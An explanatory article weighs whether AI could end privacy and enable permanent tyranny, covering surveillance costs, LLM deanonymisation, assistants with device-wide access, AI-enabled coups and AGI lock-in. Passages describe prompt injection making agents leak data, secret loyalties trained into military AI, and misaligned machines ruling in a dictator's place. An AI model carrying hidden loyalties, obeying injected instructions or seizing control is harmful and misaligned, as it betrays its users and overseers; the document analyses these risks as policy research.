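# Could advanced AI end privacy and threaten civilisation? The arguments on each side and the evidence

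## What is being claimed: the end of privacy and harm to civilisation

The debate over artificial intelligence (AI) and privacy concerns how much governments, companies and private individuals can find out about people once software can read, watch, search and draw conclusions at little cost. Some participants make a second, larger claim, that the same systems could bring lasting tyranny, take control of affairs away from humans, or help to bring down a civilisation. Writers often treat the two claims as one, but a society could lose nearly all its privacy and stay free and prosperous, or keep its privacy and be ruined by an engineered disease.

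People worried about what new machines would do to privacy long before AI. In 1890 two American lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, alarmed by photography and the popular press, argued that the law should recognise a right "to be let alone". The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, adopted in 1948, included privacy.

### What counts as a loss of privacy

In the plainest sense, a person loses privacy when other people learn something about them that they would rather those people did not know. The more the person minds, or would mind if they understood what had happened, the greater the loss. For example, someone loses almost no privacy if a colleague learns their shoe size, but a great deal if the colleague reads their therapist's notes.

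Philosophers have not agreed on this or any other definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy* ends without one that everybody accepts, and the legal scholar Daniel Solove has called privacy a "concept in disarray". American courts have also extended the word to cover decisions about contraception and abortion, where the issue is interference by others rather than what they know. The argument about AI, by contrast, is almost entirely about information.

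The most popular rival definition makes privacy a matter of control. Alan Westin, whose 1967 book shaped the field, defined it as the claim to decide when, how and how far information about oneself reaches others. Macnish (2018) argues in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World* that control is the wrong test. He imagines leaving his diary in a coffee shop and coming back half an hour later to find it on a stranger's table. He had no control over it during that time, but the stranger hands it back and explains that she did not open it. Macnish concludes that he has lost no privacy, because nobody read it.

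The diary is an analogy for mass surveillance. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the American and British signals intelligence agencies, the NSA and GCHQ, were collecting phone and internet records in bulk for analysts to search. On the control account, the agencies had invaded the privacy of whole populations, whereas on the access account, which Macnish defends, they had invaded the privacy only of people whose records somebody actually opened. Macnish still faults the agencies, because taking control of a person's information leaves that person exposed and makes it more likely that someone will read it. He thinks this harm can be worse than an actual breach of privacy.

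Menges defends the control view by proposing that the relevant control is, roughly, being the right kind of source of any information that gets out. This seems to resolve the case of the unopened diary, since no information got out. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum sets this debate aside and asks whether information flows appropriately for its setting. A patient can properly share a fact with a doctor, for example, but it is a breach if the doctor passes it to an employer.

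AI gives this dispute practical consequences. On the access account, an archive does not damage privacy while it sits unread, and most archives long went unread because reading them took too much work. People disagree about whether software counts as a reader. Elliott and Soifer (2022), in *AI Technologies, Privacy, and Security*, give a central role to beings who can understand what they learn, and argue that most complaints about AI and privacy are really about security, such as identity theft or a refused loan. But they also hold that a "perfect voyeur", a figure they borrow, violates someone's privacy by watching them even if he never does anything harmful with what he sees. People choose what to reveal because they care how others see them, and the reactions they get help them work out who they are. An observer who already knows everything prevents both. Elliott and Soifer also distinguish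 privacy that is "lost", as when a passer-by innocently reads a letter that blew out of a window, from privacy that is "violated" by someone who went looking and should not have.

The plain definition is closest to the access account. Under it, people lose privacy when somebody finds out about them, while stored records that nobody has read are a continuing risk to privacy. That risk grows as the records become easier to read, even if nobody collects any more.

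It also matters who finds out. *Social privacy* means keeping things from people in one's own communities, such as family, neighbours and colleagues. *Institutional privacy* means keeping them from organisations, such as governments and companies. A woman who takes medication for depression may have told nobody at work, while her pharmacy and insurer know. She has social privacy about her medication but very little institutional privacy. The two can move in opposite directions, and the optimistic history of privacy, in which separate bedrooms and search engines freed people from their neighbours' scrutiny, depends on that. A gossiping colleague can make her life miserable, but only an institution can act on the secrets of millions of people at once, so the larger fears about civilisation are mostly about institutional privacy.

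Much of what people treat as private is publicly available but tedious to find. Lawyers call this protection *practical obscurity*, a term that the Society of American Archivists traces to a 1989 US Supreme Court ruling. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press and others had sued for the FBI's "rap sheets", or compiled criminal records, on the Medico brothers. The Court ruled unanimously that the FBI could withhold the sheet on Charles Medico, the only brother still alive. Anyone could look up a single arrest in the place where it happened, but a private citizen still had a privacy interest in stopping the government from releasing the whole compilation. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Reporters Committee Decided Broadly* (1989) called the ruling a "strikingly broad victory" for the government.

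A reader's comment under the essay *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* gives a more everyday example. Fifty-odd students were playing a game in which they hunted one another with toy weapons. The commenter learned a target's name at nine in the morning, found her Facebook page and her course, used a timetable to work out which lecture she could not skip, and caught her leaving it at ten. None of this information was hidden, and she had been safe until then because nobody had a reason to spend an hour finding it.

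AI shortens the time it takes to identify someone from scattered data. Bloomberg Government's *Anonymization at Crossroads as AI and Global Laws Pose Hurdles* describes the "mosaic effect", in which someone combines pieces of data, such as the start and end points of anonymised journeys and public social media posts, to identify one person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) argues that practical obscurity, the difficulty of tracing someone, no longer protects people who post under invented names. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, pick up the same clues that a good investigator would, for a few dollars or less.

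### Three strengths of the privacy claim

"AI will end privacy" can mean several things, and they need very different amounts of evidence.

The mildest version of the claim is that privacy erodes. Other people and organisations learn more about the average person than they used to, and that person minds, or would if they knew. A rise in successful re-identification, which means linking an anonymous or pseudonymous record to a named person, would be strong evidence for this.

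A bigger claim is that privacy becomes *hard to keep*. People can still have it, but they have to spend money or give up convenience or company. Two more comments under *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* give examples. One reader adds phrases and sentence structures they wouldn't normally use, ideally a different set for each platform, to confuse any software trying to match the accounts, and admits that the spelling and grammar suffer. Another suggests having a language model paraphrase everything, so that the text has the model's style instead of the writer's. Both methods may well work, but the writer gives up their own voice. Someone who also leaves their phone at home and avoids driving, because phones and number plates both reveal location, gives up a lot for privacy that their grandparents had without any effort.

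The strongest claim is that privacy becomes impossible, so that no effort would keep an ordinary person's affairs from someone determined to know them. One commenter on the same essay writes, "There will be no privacy anymore". The commenter's argument is political: governments will ask for more access in order to stop some abhorrent crime, and anyone who objects will seem to side with the criminals. The technical argument is that people cannot easily alter some of the signals they give off, such as their heartbeat, which, as the essay points out, an ordinary camera can detect from faint changes of colour in the face.

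The claim that privacy is impossible is hard to establish, because one dependable way to keep something private would refute it, even a walk in the woods with a discreet friend and no phones. Lermen and colleagues built agents that correctly identified the people behind about two-thirds of a set of test profiles. This is good evidence that privacy is eroding and becoming harder to keep, but it doesn't show that nobody can hide, particularly as the people in the test had themselves linked their accounts to their real names.

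### What counts as civilisational harm

Harm is *civilisational* if it damages a whole society's survival, freedom or ability to correct its mistakes, and is very hard to reverse. The second condition excludes many harms, including serious ones. The WannaCry cyberattack, which Bales (2025) mentions in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, was a national emergency that cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, but it doesn't qualify because the health service recovered.

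Bales uses a narrower idea, existential catastrophe, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord's examples are human extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship. Civilisational harm includes all of these and some smaller disasters. A country that spent two centuries under a regime it could not remove would have suffered civilisational harm, even if humanity as a whole were doing well.

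Extinction, collapse and lasting loss of freedom are all hard to undo, but they have little else in common. Extinction leaves nobody to recover. The survivors of a collapse lose the institutions and much of the know-how that supported their way of life, and the loss is permanent only if their descendants cannot rebuild. A society that has lost its freedom may still have working power and trains, but nobody inside it can remove the people in charge or openly say that they are wrong. When a regime or some other state of affairs becomes able to resist change for a very long time, the usual term is *lock-in*. Privacy bears most directly on the loss of freedom, since it is much harder to see how reading everyone's messages could by itself cause extinction.

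### The chain between the two claims

An argument from lost privacy to civilisational harm has four links, and it needs all of them.

The first step in the argument is that AI lets somebody learn more about people than they could before. This step can fail because the data do not exist, because the software guesses wrong, or because a system is designed to prevent it. *Secure multiparty computation*, for example, lets several parties compute a result together without any of them seeing the others' data.

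Organisations then have to use what they could learn. In the United States the police need a warrant to look at many kinds of record, and budgets and public anger also restrain them. In *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity*, Alston and Carugati define a state's "legibility" as what it can reliably observe *and act upon*. A recording is of limited use to officials who may not act on it. They distinguish legibility from privacy, the protected sphere, and from "opacity", the amount that actually goes unseen. In their theory, opacity depends on institutions and individuals as well as on technology.

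*Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* lists three ways a society can respond when hidden facts are exposed: accept them, purge the people concerned, or pretend not to know. The author, who is gay, thinks that greater visibility helped Americans to accept gay people, but notes that the same knowledge would let a boys' school expel its gay pupils. So a loss of privacy can help a minority in one place and endanger it in another. In this argument, the harm to civilisation would come mainly from purges.

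The third link is that using knowledge about people can give the user power over them or make them afraid to speak and act freely. Bales notes that states can use AI surveillance to enforce repressive laws and identify protesters, and that anyone holding such knowledge can use it for blackmail. In 1983 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, ruling on a census law, held that people who cannot tell who knows what about them may no longer feel able to plan and decide freely. Researchers call one form of this the *chilling effect*: people avoid lawful speech, reading or association because they think they are watched. If enough people stop asking awkward questions, a society loses one of its main ways of finding its mistakes. But many uses have neither effect. A credit card company, for example, knows a great deal about its customers and mostly just bills them. Power may also stay dispersed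 if rival organisations check one another and citizens can scrutinise the officials who watch them.

Finally, the result has to be hard to reverse. East Germany watched its population very closely for four decades, then collapsed within months. Elections, courts, revolts, foreign rivals and the deaths of rulers have ended many bad regimes, so anyone making the argument needs a reason to think AI would stop these from working.

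Each link in the chain depends on the ones before it, so the chain as a whole is less likely than its individual links may suggest. Suppose, to use invented figures, that someone thinks it 90 per cent likely that AI will reveal much more about people, 80 per cent likely that organisations will then make full use of it, 40 per cent likely that this will concentrate power or stifle inquiry, and 20 per cent likely that the damage will then last. Multiplying these gives a little under 6 per cent. That person can believe that privacy is in deep trouble and still think it fairly unlikely that disaster will come about this way, though a 6 per cent chance would also be frightening given what is at stake.

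AI could also threaten civilisation without first ending privacy. Bales lists inference and surveillance as one harm from AI among several, alongside cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, accidents in critical systems, and lower wages or unemployment. In his "polycrisis", these harms worsen one another until together they cause a catastrophe. He assumes that no single actor dominates the world and that change comes slowly enough for people to follow. He argues only that this scenario is plausible enough to deserve study, not that it is likely. His paper does show that strong privacy laws would leave much of the danger in place. Causation can also run the other way, since a dictatorship may take power by ordinary means and install surveillance cameras afterwards.

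### The main positions

Many people hold more than one of the following views, and some of them combine easily.

- **Privacy will end.** Recording, reading and interpreting are becoming so cheap that almost nothing discoverable will stay undiscovered.
- **Tyranny could become permanent.** AI could do the work of a ruler's informers, police and officials, and so remove the people whose refusal has brought tyrannies down.
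- **Civilisation could fall without a surveillance state.** It might go through weapons, through interacting crises, or through *gradual disempowerment*, in which humans lose influence over their institutions step by step as AI replaces their work and judgement.
- **A dangerous world needs more surveillance.** If AI puts the means of mass killing into many more hands, a society may have to watch its members more closely in order to survive.
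- **Society will have time to adapt.** *Diffusion*, the spread of a technology into ordinary use, is slow enough for *institutional adaptation*, meaning changes in law, courts, company practice and social norms.
- **Privacy can grow.** Technology has often given people more of it, and new methods could let institutions do their jobs while learning much less about the people they serve.

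## The case that AI will end privacy by making surveillance cheap

When watching one person meant paying another to do it, most people went unwatched because finding out about them was not worth the expense. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* (2026) predicts that cheap machine intelligence will lead to much more recording of information, much more processing of those records, and much subtler interpretation of what they contain.

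### Recording, processing and interpretation

Recording became cheap before language models arrived. No police force could afford a stake-out on every corner, but many cameras now film the street from shops. Anyone who links enough of these cameras can follow people across a city. People also wear watches that record their heartbeats. Schneier on Security's *Digital Threat Modeling Under Authoritarianism* (2025) contrasts the data that companies gather, such as a year of someone's precise locations, with the tax returns, police records and medical histories that governments can hold.

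Most of these records used to go unread. Ball (2026), in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, recalls that the NSA spent billions of dollars on mass collection but could show Congress only that it had caught one $8,500 donation to the Somali terror group al-Shabab. The agency collected far more than it could analyse, much as London's cameras film streets that nobody is watching. Ball thinks AI has removed that limit. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, describes a similar hypothesis, that a flood of information overwhelms government officials but improves an AI system.

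Interpretation means drawing conclusions that aren't in the records. The essay's example is a 2018 study in which Wang and Kosinski trained a neural network to guess from dating-site photographs whether people were gay. It was right about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for human judges and 50 per cent for random guessing. Critics replied that the software was mostly detecting styling choices, which people can change.

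Half the people in that sample were gay, which makes the software look more useful than it would be in the general population. Suppose it were right about four in five people of either orientation and were run on 1,000 people, of whom 50 were gay. It would flag 40 of the 50 as gay, but also 190 of the 950 straight people. Its *precision*, the share of flagged people who were actually gay, would be about 17 per cent. *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, a reader's collection of excerpts from Harari's book, includes his warning that total surveillance may produce a very distorted picture of human beings. Wrong guesses could still do harm, since a school that wants to expel its gay pupils may act on them anyway.

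### Why cost matters so much

In *Nexus*, Harari writes that computer monitoring may make it possible for the first time to annihilate privacy completely. Business Today's *From living rooms to borders* (2024) quotes the book: "In a world where humans monitored humans, privacy was the default". In an interview on the Brazilian site IHU (2025), Harari pointed out that Stalin could not have employed some 400 million agents to watch 200 million citizens.

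If anything, Harari's figure is too low. A week has 168 hours, so watching one person around the clock takes more than four people working 40 hours each. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 full-time staff in a country of some 16 million, and even with its many informers it had to choose whom to follow closely.

American judges have reasoned similarly. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and monitored it for 28 days. All nine Supreme Court justices held that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical".

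Alito gave no figures, so Bankston and Soltani (2014) calculated some in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*. Following a car covertly for 28 days takes five cars with an agent in each and costs about $184,800. With a radio beeper, two agents in a single car can do it for $70,760. The largest proportional drop comes with a GPS tracker, which needs no agents to follow the car and costs $240, most of it pay for the agents who install and remove it. In 2009 the phone company Sprint charged the police $30 a month to report a customer's phone location.

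But Bankston and Soltani's figures cover only the cost of collecting locations. An agent still had to review them on a map and work out what the suspect was doing. AI could remove much of the cost of that work too.

### What a fixed budget buys

A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. The $50 an hour for an FBI agent's time and Sprint's $30 monthly fee come from Bankston and Soltani, and all the other inputs are illustrative.

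Suppose an agency has $10 million a year to spend on surveillance. An analyst paid $50 an hour takes an hour to read one day of a person's messages, calls and location records, so watching that person costs $18,250 a year. Software reads the same records for five cents a day, or $18.25 a year. Whenever the software flags a day's records as suspicious, an analyst spends an hour checking them.

| How the agency works | Cost per person per year | People watched |
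|---|---|---|
| Analysts read everything | $18,250 | about 550 |
| Software reads everything, nobody checks | $18.25 | about 550,000 |
| Software reads, analysts check 1 day in 1,000 | $36.50 | about 270,000 |
| Software reads, analysts check 1 day in 100 | $200.75 | about 50,000 |
| Software reads, analysts check 1 day in 1,000, agency pays $30 a month for each phone's location | $396.50 | about 25,000 |

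If nobody checks its output, the software lets the agency watch a thousand times as many people. If it flags one day in a hundred for analysts to check, the agency can watch only about ninety times as many, and it again spends most of its money on analysts. Making the software free would then add only about a tenth to the number of people watched, so the agency would gain more from fewer false alarms than from cheaper computing. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* makes a similarly restrained guess that it might make sense to look at a hundred times as many phone records.

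In the last row, buying the data costs far more than reading it. An organisation avoids that expense if it already has the records or if the people it targets hand them over.

### Assistants that can read everything

People have begun handing their records to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, has been warning about agents since 2025. One of her examples was an agent that books a concert and tells the user's friends. It would need the user's payment details, calendar and messages, and therefore what she called "something that looks like root permission", or control of the whole device (TechRadar, *Agentic AI has “profound” issues with security and privacy, Signal President says*).

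In 2026 Meredith Whittaker responded to a prediction by Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, that the company's Copilot assistant would do people's Christmas shopping after listening in on the family group chat. According to The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*, she said this would require access to information including her credit card, browser, home address and Signal messages, which she called "a kind of a backdoor".

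Signal's end-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's phone and unscrambles it only on the recipient's, so nobody in between can read it. But the message appears on the recipient's screen as ordinary text, so software with access to the screen can read it without breaking the encryption.

In *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, Whittaker (2026) announced in November that Signal would block the screen-reading assistants built into Apple's and Google's phone software. In *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, Klosowski (2026) welcomed the block on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and noted that it is on by default. Whittaker calls the block incomplete. An agent might still find messages among the phone's files, and Signal could not yet offer the block on Macs. A user who switches it off to take a screenshot also exposes everyone they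 correspond with, however careful those people are.

If an agent with this access does all its processing on the phone, the user's secrets may stay there. But attackers can hide instructions in a web page that trick an agent into sending data out. *AI agents are an 'existential threat' to secure messaging* (Nolan, 2025) describes this technique, called prompt injection, as a particular weakness of agents. Nolan also reports that Meta has responded to such worries by saying its assistant cannot read messages unless users send them to it. If so, a company can offer an assistant in a messaging app without letting it see everything. Whittaker wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to give every app an easy way to opt out, and she is "cautiously optimistic" because some of them have begun talking to Signal about it.

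People also confide in chatbots directly. Signal's creator, Moxie Marlinspike, says these conversations feel private but amount to "a huge group chat", because companies store the text and use it for training and analysis. According to *Marlinspike says AI safety builds 'a machinery of mass surveillance'* (Constantin, 2026), he objects especially to how AI companies look for misuse, which he describes as scoring everything users do for "badness" and sending the worst of it to human reviewers. Marlinspike has his own product to promote, a chatbot service called Confer, and says only the user can read its conversations. If it works as he describes, a chatbot can be useful without its operator seeing what people tell it, and the large companies could offer the same.

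### The ratchet

Companies that monitor chatbots for misuse have a serious reason to do so, and *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* expects mass surveillance in general to begin for serious reasons too. New technology lets attackers do more damage, which makes it more valuable to catch them before they act. The author doubts that governments worried about terrorism, rival powers and dangerous small groups will forgo the tools to do this. Less serious uses would then follow, each easy to add and hard to undo.

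Once a government has paid for cameras, databases and trained staff to find terrorists, using them to find fare-dodgers costs very little more. It is also hard to limit the information to one purpose. Border agents who search a traveller's phone for links to a terrorist network can also see whether the traveller has criticised President Trump. Many uses against minor offences and nuisances are popular, and the essay's author would happily have the local subway use facial recognition to ban its most antisocial passengers.

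One reader commenting on *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* asked why easier access to information in one area should remove the legal and cultural barriers in another, and a second found the essay "a bit inevitabilist". They have a point, because a second use of information can become free and still be illegal.

The best reply is that surveillance can spread without anyone repealing a law. Lipton (2026), in *“Free” Surveillance Tech Still Comes At A High And Dangerous Cost*, describes how vendors, federal agencies and rich donors give American police forces equipment such as number-plate readers. This bypasses local oversight and opens the data to other bodies, including the immigration agency ICE. A council that never has to vote on the money loses its usual chance to refuse. But it could insist on voting on free equipment too, so people can still reverse the spread of surveillance if they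 notice it in time.

### Acceptance, purging and pretended ignorance

The essay presents pretended ignorance as the least appealing of its three responses to exposed facts, but acknowledges that cherished parts of society depend on it. Laws against racial discrimination, for instance, require a lender to decide as though it did not know an applicant's race. Keeping up this pretence takes continual skilled work, because software can work out race from a combination of facts that are each harmless to use. Data scientists have developed statistical methods to prevent this.

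The author would rather see more acceptance of how people already behave. For example, if most drivers exceed the speed limit by 20 miles an hour, a state that tracks every car should raise the limit to match. The author also wants systems that catch officials who abuse surveillance, and advises readers to start behaving as if someone were watching them.

Several readers objected to that last piece of advice. They argued that caution now does nothing to protect old posts under a pseudonym, and that opinions that are respectable today may be taboo in fifteen years, when the records will still exist. Another reader wanted "some sand in the gears of government" for when it does things people don't want.

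### From possible to actual

None of this proves that anyone will watch everybody, or that the law will allow it. Ball warns that all-pervasive surveillance is "now a matter of policy and budget priorities alone", but that means much still depends on policy.

Law can restore some of the cost that technology removes. Bankston and Soltani suggest that courts treat a new technique as violating a reasonable expectation of privacy if it is at least ten times cheaper than the old way of getting the same information, though they concede that the number is somewhat arbitrary. If the agency in the example needed a yearly warrant for each person it watched, and each warrant took ten hours of paid work, that would add $500 a person. The agency could then afford to watch at most 20,000 people, even if the software cost nothing and never needed checking. This protection works only if the warrant rule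 covers bulk data. In Ball's scenario, federal agencies identify protesters from datasets they bought legally.

Warrant rules don't stop stalkers or blackmailers, who need nobody's authorisation to spy. Often the main thing stopping them was the effort involved, so the argument that AI will end privacy by making surveillance easier is strongest for social privacy. Most private snoops cannot get into phone records or camera networks, but police staff can, and one concern in the essay is staff who want to know what their ex-girlfriends are doing.

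## The case that AI could make tyranny permanent

East Germany's close surveillance of its people did not save the regime. In October 1989 large crowds marched in Leipzig, and the security forces did not shoot. The Soviet Union, which had used tanks to put down an East German uprising in 1953, kept its troops in their barracks. Anyone who thinks AI could make a tyranny permanent therefore has to explain how a regime could use it to deal with disobedient soldiers and foreign powers as well as crowds.

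Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, calls permanent tyranny an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is stuck in a terrible form. He divides such dystopias into those that nobody wants, those that most people want, and "enforced" ones, which some people impose on the rest. Lasting tyranny would be the enforced kind.

The economist Bryan Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. He made the estimate in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter he wrote long before modern AI, and repeated it on Econlib (2008). He admits that it involves guesswork. In an earlier Econlib post (2005), he wrote that the best thing about totalitarian regimes is that the main ones did not last long.

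Past dictatorships ended or softened in several ways, and a permanent regime would have to block nearly all of them. As an invented example, suppose a dictatorship faces five separate risks, each with a 1 per cent chance of ending it in any year: a revolt, defections among its own forces, a failed succession, a disastrous mistake and a foreign enemy. It has even odds of lasting about 14 years. If AI removes four of those risks, the regime has even odds of lasting 69 years, but still only a 13 per cent chance of reaching two centuries. To have even odds of lasting a thousand years, it would need a combined risk below 0.07 per cent a year.

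### Revolt

A revolt needs many people to act at once, and each of them is safer at home unless the others turn up. A government that can find the organisers early may be able to stop a revolt before it starts.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks AI could do much more than find organisers. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he imagines a system that reads billions of conversations, lists everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so, and stamps out disloyalty before it spreads. He adds drones that could follow every citizen, and AI companions that get to know people over years and shape their opinions. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

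Some of this is already possible. Software can transcribe speech, sort messages by political opinion and recognise a face that is on file. But for a complete list of dissenters, Amodei assumes an AI that can break into practically any computer in the world. He also imagines an army of millions or billions of fully autonomous drones, though he accepts that the drones in Ukraine are not yet fully autonomous. As evidence for mass persuasion, he cites some users who have become delusional or fallen in love while talking to chatbots. Converting most of a population would be much harder, especially if people knew that the government ran the chatbot.

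*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) found no good evidence that machine learning allows general mind control. It points out that algorithms struggle even to make shoppers prefer one product to a nearly identical one. The paper was written before ChatGPT and is about social media feeds and targeted advertising, so its evidence applies less to an AI companion that talks to someone every day.

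False alarms would also be a bigger problem than they were for the software that guessed who was gay, because dissidents are much rarer. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) consider a system that is 99 per cent accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will probably catch nearly all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The regime can make the system less sensitive and miss more of its enemies, or leave it as it is and anger people who had been loyal. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's "calibration dilemma", and say that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic.

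That claim is too strong. A second check that was equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes would cut the 10,000 to about 100, and AI makes second checks easy to run. In practice, two checks on the same data tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. A brutal enough regime may also be willing to arrest innocent people.

Their other argument, that people adapt to surveillance, is harder to answer. Once people know what the software looks for, they use code words, switch platforms or leave their phones at home. Some protests also have few organisers to arrest. In November 2022 people in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper in anger at covid lockdowns, and within weeks the government dropped most of the restrictions. It also detained some of the protesters, and the Communist Party stayed in power.

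After the protests that began in 2022, Iran installed AI cameras to catch women breaking its dress code. The cameras did not prevent an uprising in all 31 provinces in January 2026, and the government had to rely on people who were willing to shoot. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

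### Defection by soldiers and officials

Autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. In December 1989 the Romanian army changed sides, and within days Nicolae Ceaușescu, who had ruled for 24 years, was dead. Amodei sees this dependence on people as the main constraint on today's autocracies, because there is a limit to how inhumane most people will be. A drone army has no such limit unless someone builds one in.

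*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives the fullest version of this argument. It divides successful rebellions into those that the state's essential supporters join or allow, and those that win even though these supporters fight back. If machines did the work of the army, the police and the civil service, the first kind could not happen, and the second would require the public to defeat the machines.

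The argument is sound if machines can do all that work, including generating power and repairing other machines, and if they reliably obey. Both conditions need AI far beyond today's, which can write excellent software but can't run a prison. But partial automation could matter much sooner, because a ruler who needs 5,000 loyal people can choose them more carefully and pay them better than one who needs half a million.

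The same reasoning applies to seizing power in the first place, including in a democracy. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways this could happen. The head of a government or company could order AI systems to be loyal to them personally. Someone could train a secret loyalty into systems that the army later adopts, and those systems might pass it on to any successors they helped to build. Or a small group could have sole use of AI that is much better than human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking. In each case the plotters would not need the many collaborators that coups have always required. The report assumes that AI will outperform the best people in these fields and that institutions will give it important work without adequate checks.

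The forum post *Mythos and AI-Enabled Coups* argues that AI is already close to making coups easier. Anthropic's Claude Mythos makes attacks on digital infrastructure quicker and easier, so a smaller group could cause disruption at a critical moment. The author also expects rival companies, and eventually freely available models, to catch up. If they do, defenders would soon have such tools as well as plotters. Even after knocking out a power grid, plotters would still have to get the country to obey them.

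An AI system might refuse to take part. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train systems to refuse to help with coups, and to test them for hidden loyalties. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that courts and legislatures oversee autonomous weapons, perhaps with a judge or a legal panel holding an off switch, and that governments never use fully autonomous weapons on their own people. These measures could stop a coup in a country that had already adopted them, but they would do little against an established dictator, who could have the systems retrained to comply.

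The machines might also disobey the dictator. Finnveden and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend, which researchers call the alignment problem. That should worry a dictator, but it gives his subjects little reason for hope. If he gives his army to machines that then stop obeying him, Finnveden and colleagues think the machines will probably rule in his place.

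Amodei has a stake in this debate, since Anthropic supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies and has quarrelled with the Pentagon over limits on its use. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, then about democracies that lead in AI, then about undemocratic countries with large datacentres. He ranks AI companies fourth, which he admits is "somewhat awkward" for him to say.

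### The ruler's death

The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died in 1953. After Mao's death in 1976, Deng Xiaoping let most Chinese people return to fairly normal lives. In Caplan's view, successions like these did more than anything else to change the ideology of both regimes.

One finding seems to contradict him. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged. But the figure is that low because most dictators lose power before they grow old. If AI protected them from coups and revolts, many more would rule until they died, so ending ageing would extend their rule by much more.

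AI might lead to medicine that stops rulers ageing. A more novel suggestion is that a ruler's goals could outlive him without a human successor. The philanthropist Holden Karnofsky had already argued that advanced AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but in *Weak point in “most important century”*, on Cold Takes, he called this one of the weakest parts of his case. He described his treatment as "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that it rested partly on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Riedel then co-wrote the much more detailed *AGI and Lock-in*, which assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

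The first step in the paper is to store the founder's goal. A founder can write a constitution, but later generations reinterpret it when they face questions he never considered. With AGI, he could instead leave behind an artificial mind that had studied his views at length and could rule on new cases.

Digital copies make this mind very hard to corrupt by accident. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of being damaged between inspections, independently of the others. With three copies, the chance that most are damaged at the same inspection is about 1 in 3,400. With five, it is about 1 in 100,000. If the copies are on different continents, only a global disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

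The regime then needs AI workers that act on the goal. Finnveden and colleagues think this is an easier form of the alignment problem than the one most researchers worry about. Human-level AI would be enough, the regime could use slow and expensive methods because it could ban competing systems, and a ruler might settle for a close approximation to his wishes.

Copying cannot prevent all change, because an AI system may come to want different things as it learns about the world, even if its hardware works perfectly. So the regime would regularly reset its AI workers to an earlier, tested state. For a difficult decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original mind, give each the facts in a different order, and compare their rulings. If some line of argument kept changing their minds, the regime could forbid it, and in the extreme case it could stop all philosophy and new technology.

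Finally, the regime has to prevent anyone from overthrowing it. The paper considers giving every person an AI guard. It estimates that renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. Guarding one person around the clock would therefore have cost about $88,000 a year, and the world had enough chips for only a few million guards. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade, so ten years later the cost might be between $290 and $14,600. According to the paper, much less surveillance would probably be enough, aimed mainly at stopping people from building powerful weapons.

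They conclude that AGI could let an institution pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They are confident about the storage and about a dominant regime's ability to defend itself, but less sure that AI systems would adopt the right goals and keep them. They argue that such a regime is feasible but say little about how likely it is. They write that perhaps almost nobody would want an institution whose goals they could not later change themselves.

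That last point is serious, because many dictators have cared more about their own comfort than about the distant future. The paper's answer is that a ruler need not decide on permanent rule all at once. He could make himself secure for a few decades, then for a few centuries, and end up with a permanent regime he never exactly planned.

A tyranny lasting two hundred years would need far less than this. People can already copy an AI model exactly and run it unchanged for as long as they have suitable hardware. But today's models lack the competence to run a state unaided and the reliability to do it faithfully.

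### Bad information at the top

Dictators are often badly informed because people are afraid to tell them the truth. When a new disease appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, the local authorities punished the doctor who raised the alarm and kept reporting no new cases. Farrell and colleagues contrast this with democracies, where governments learn of their failures from elections, newspapers and opposition parties, whether they want to or not.

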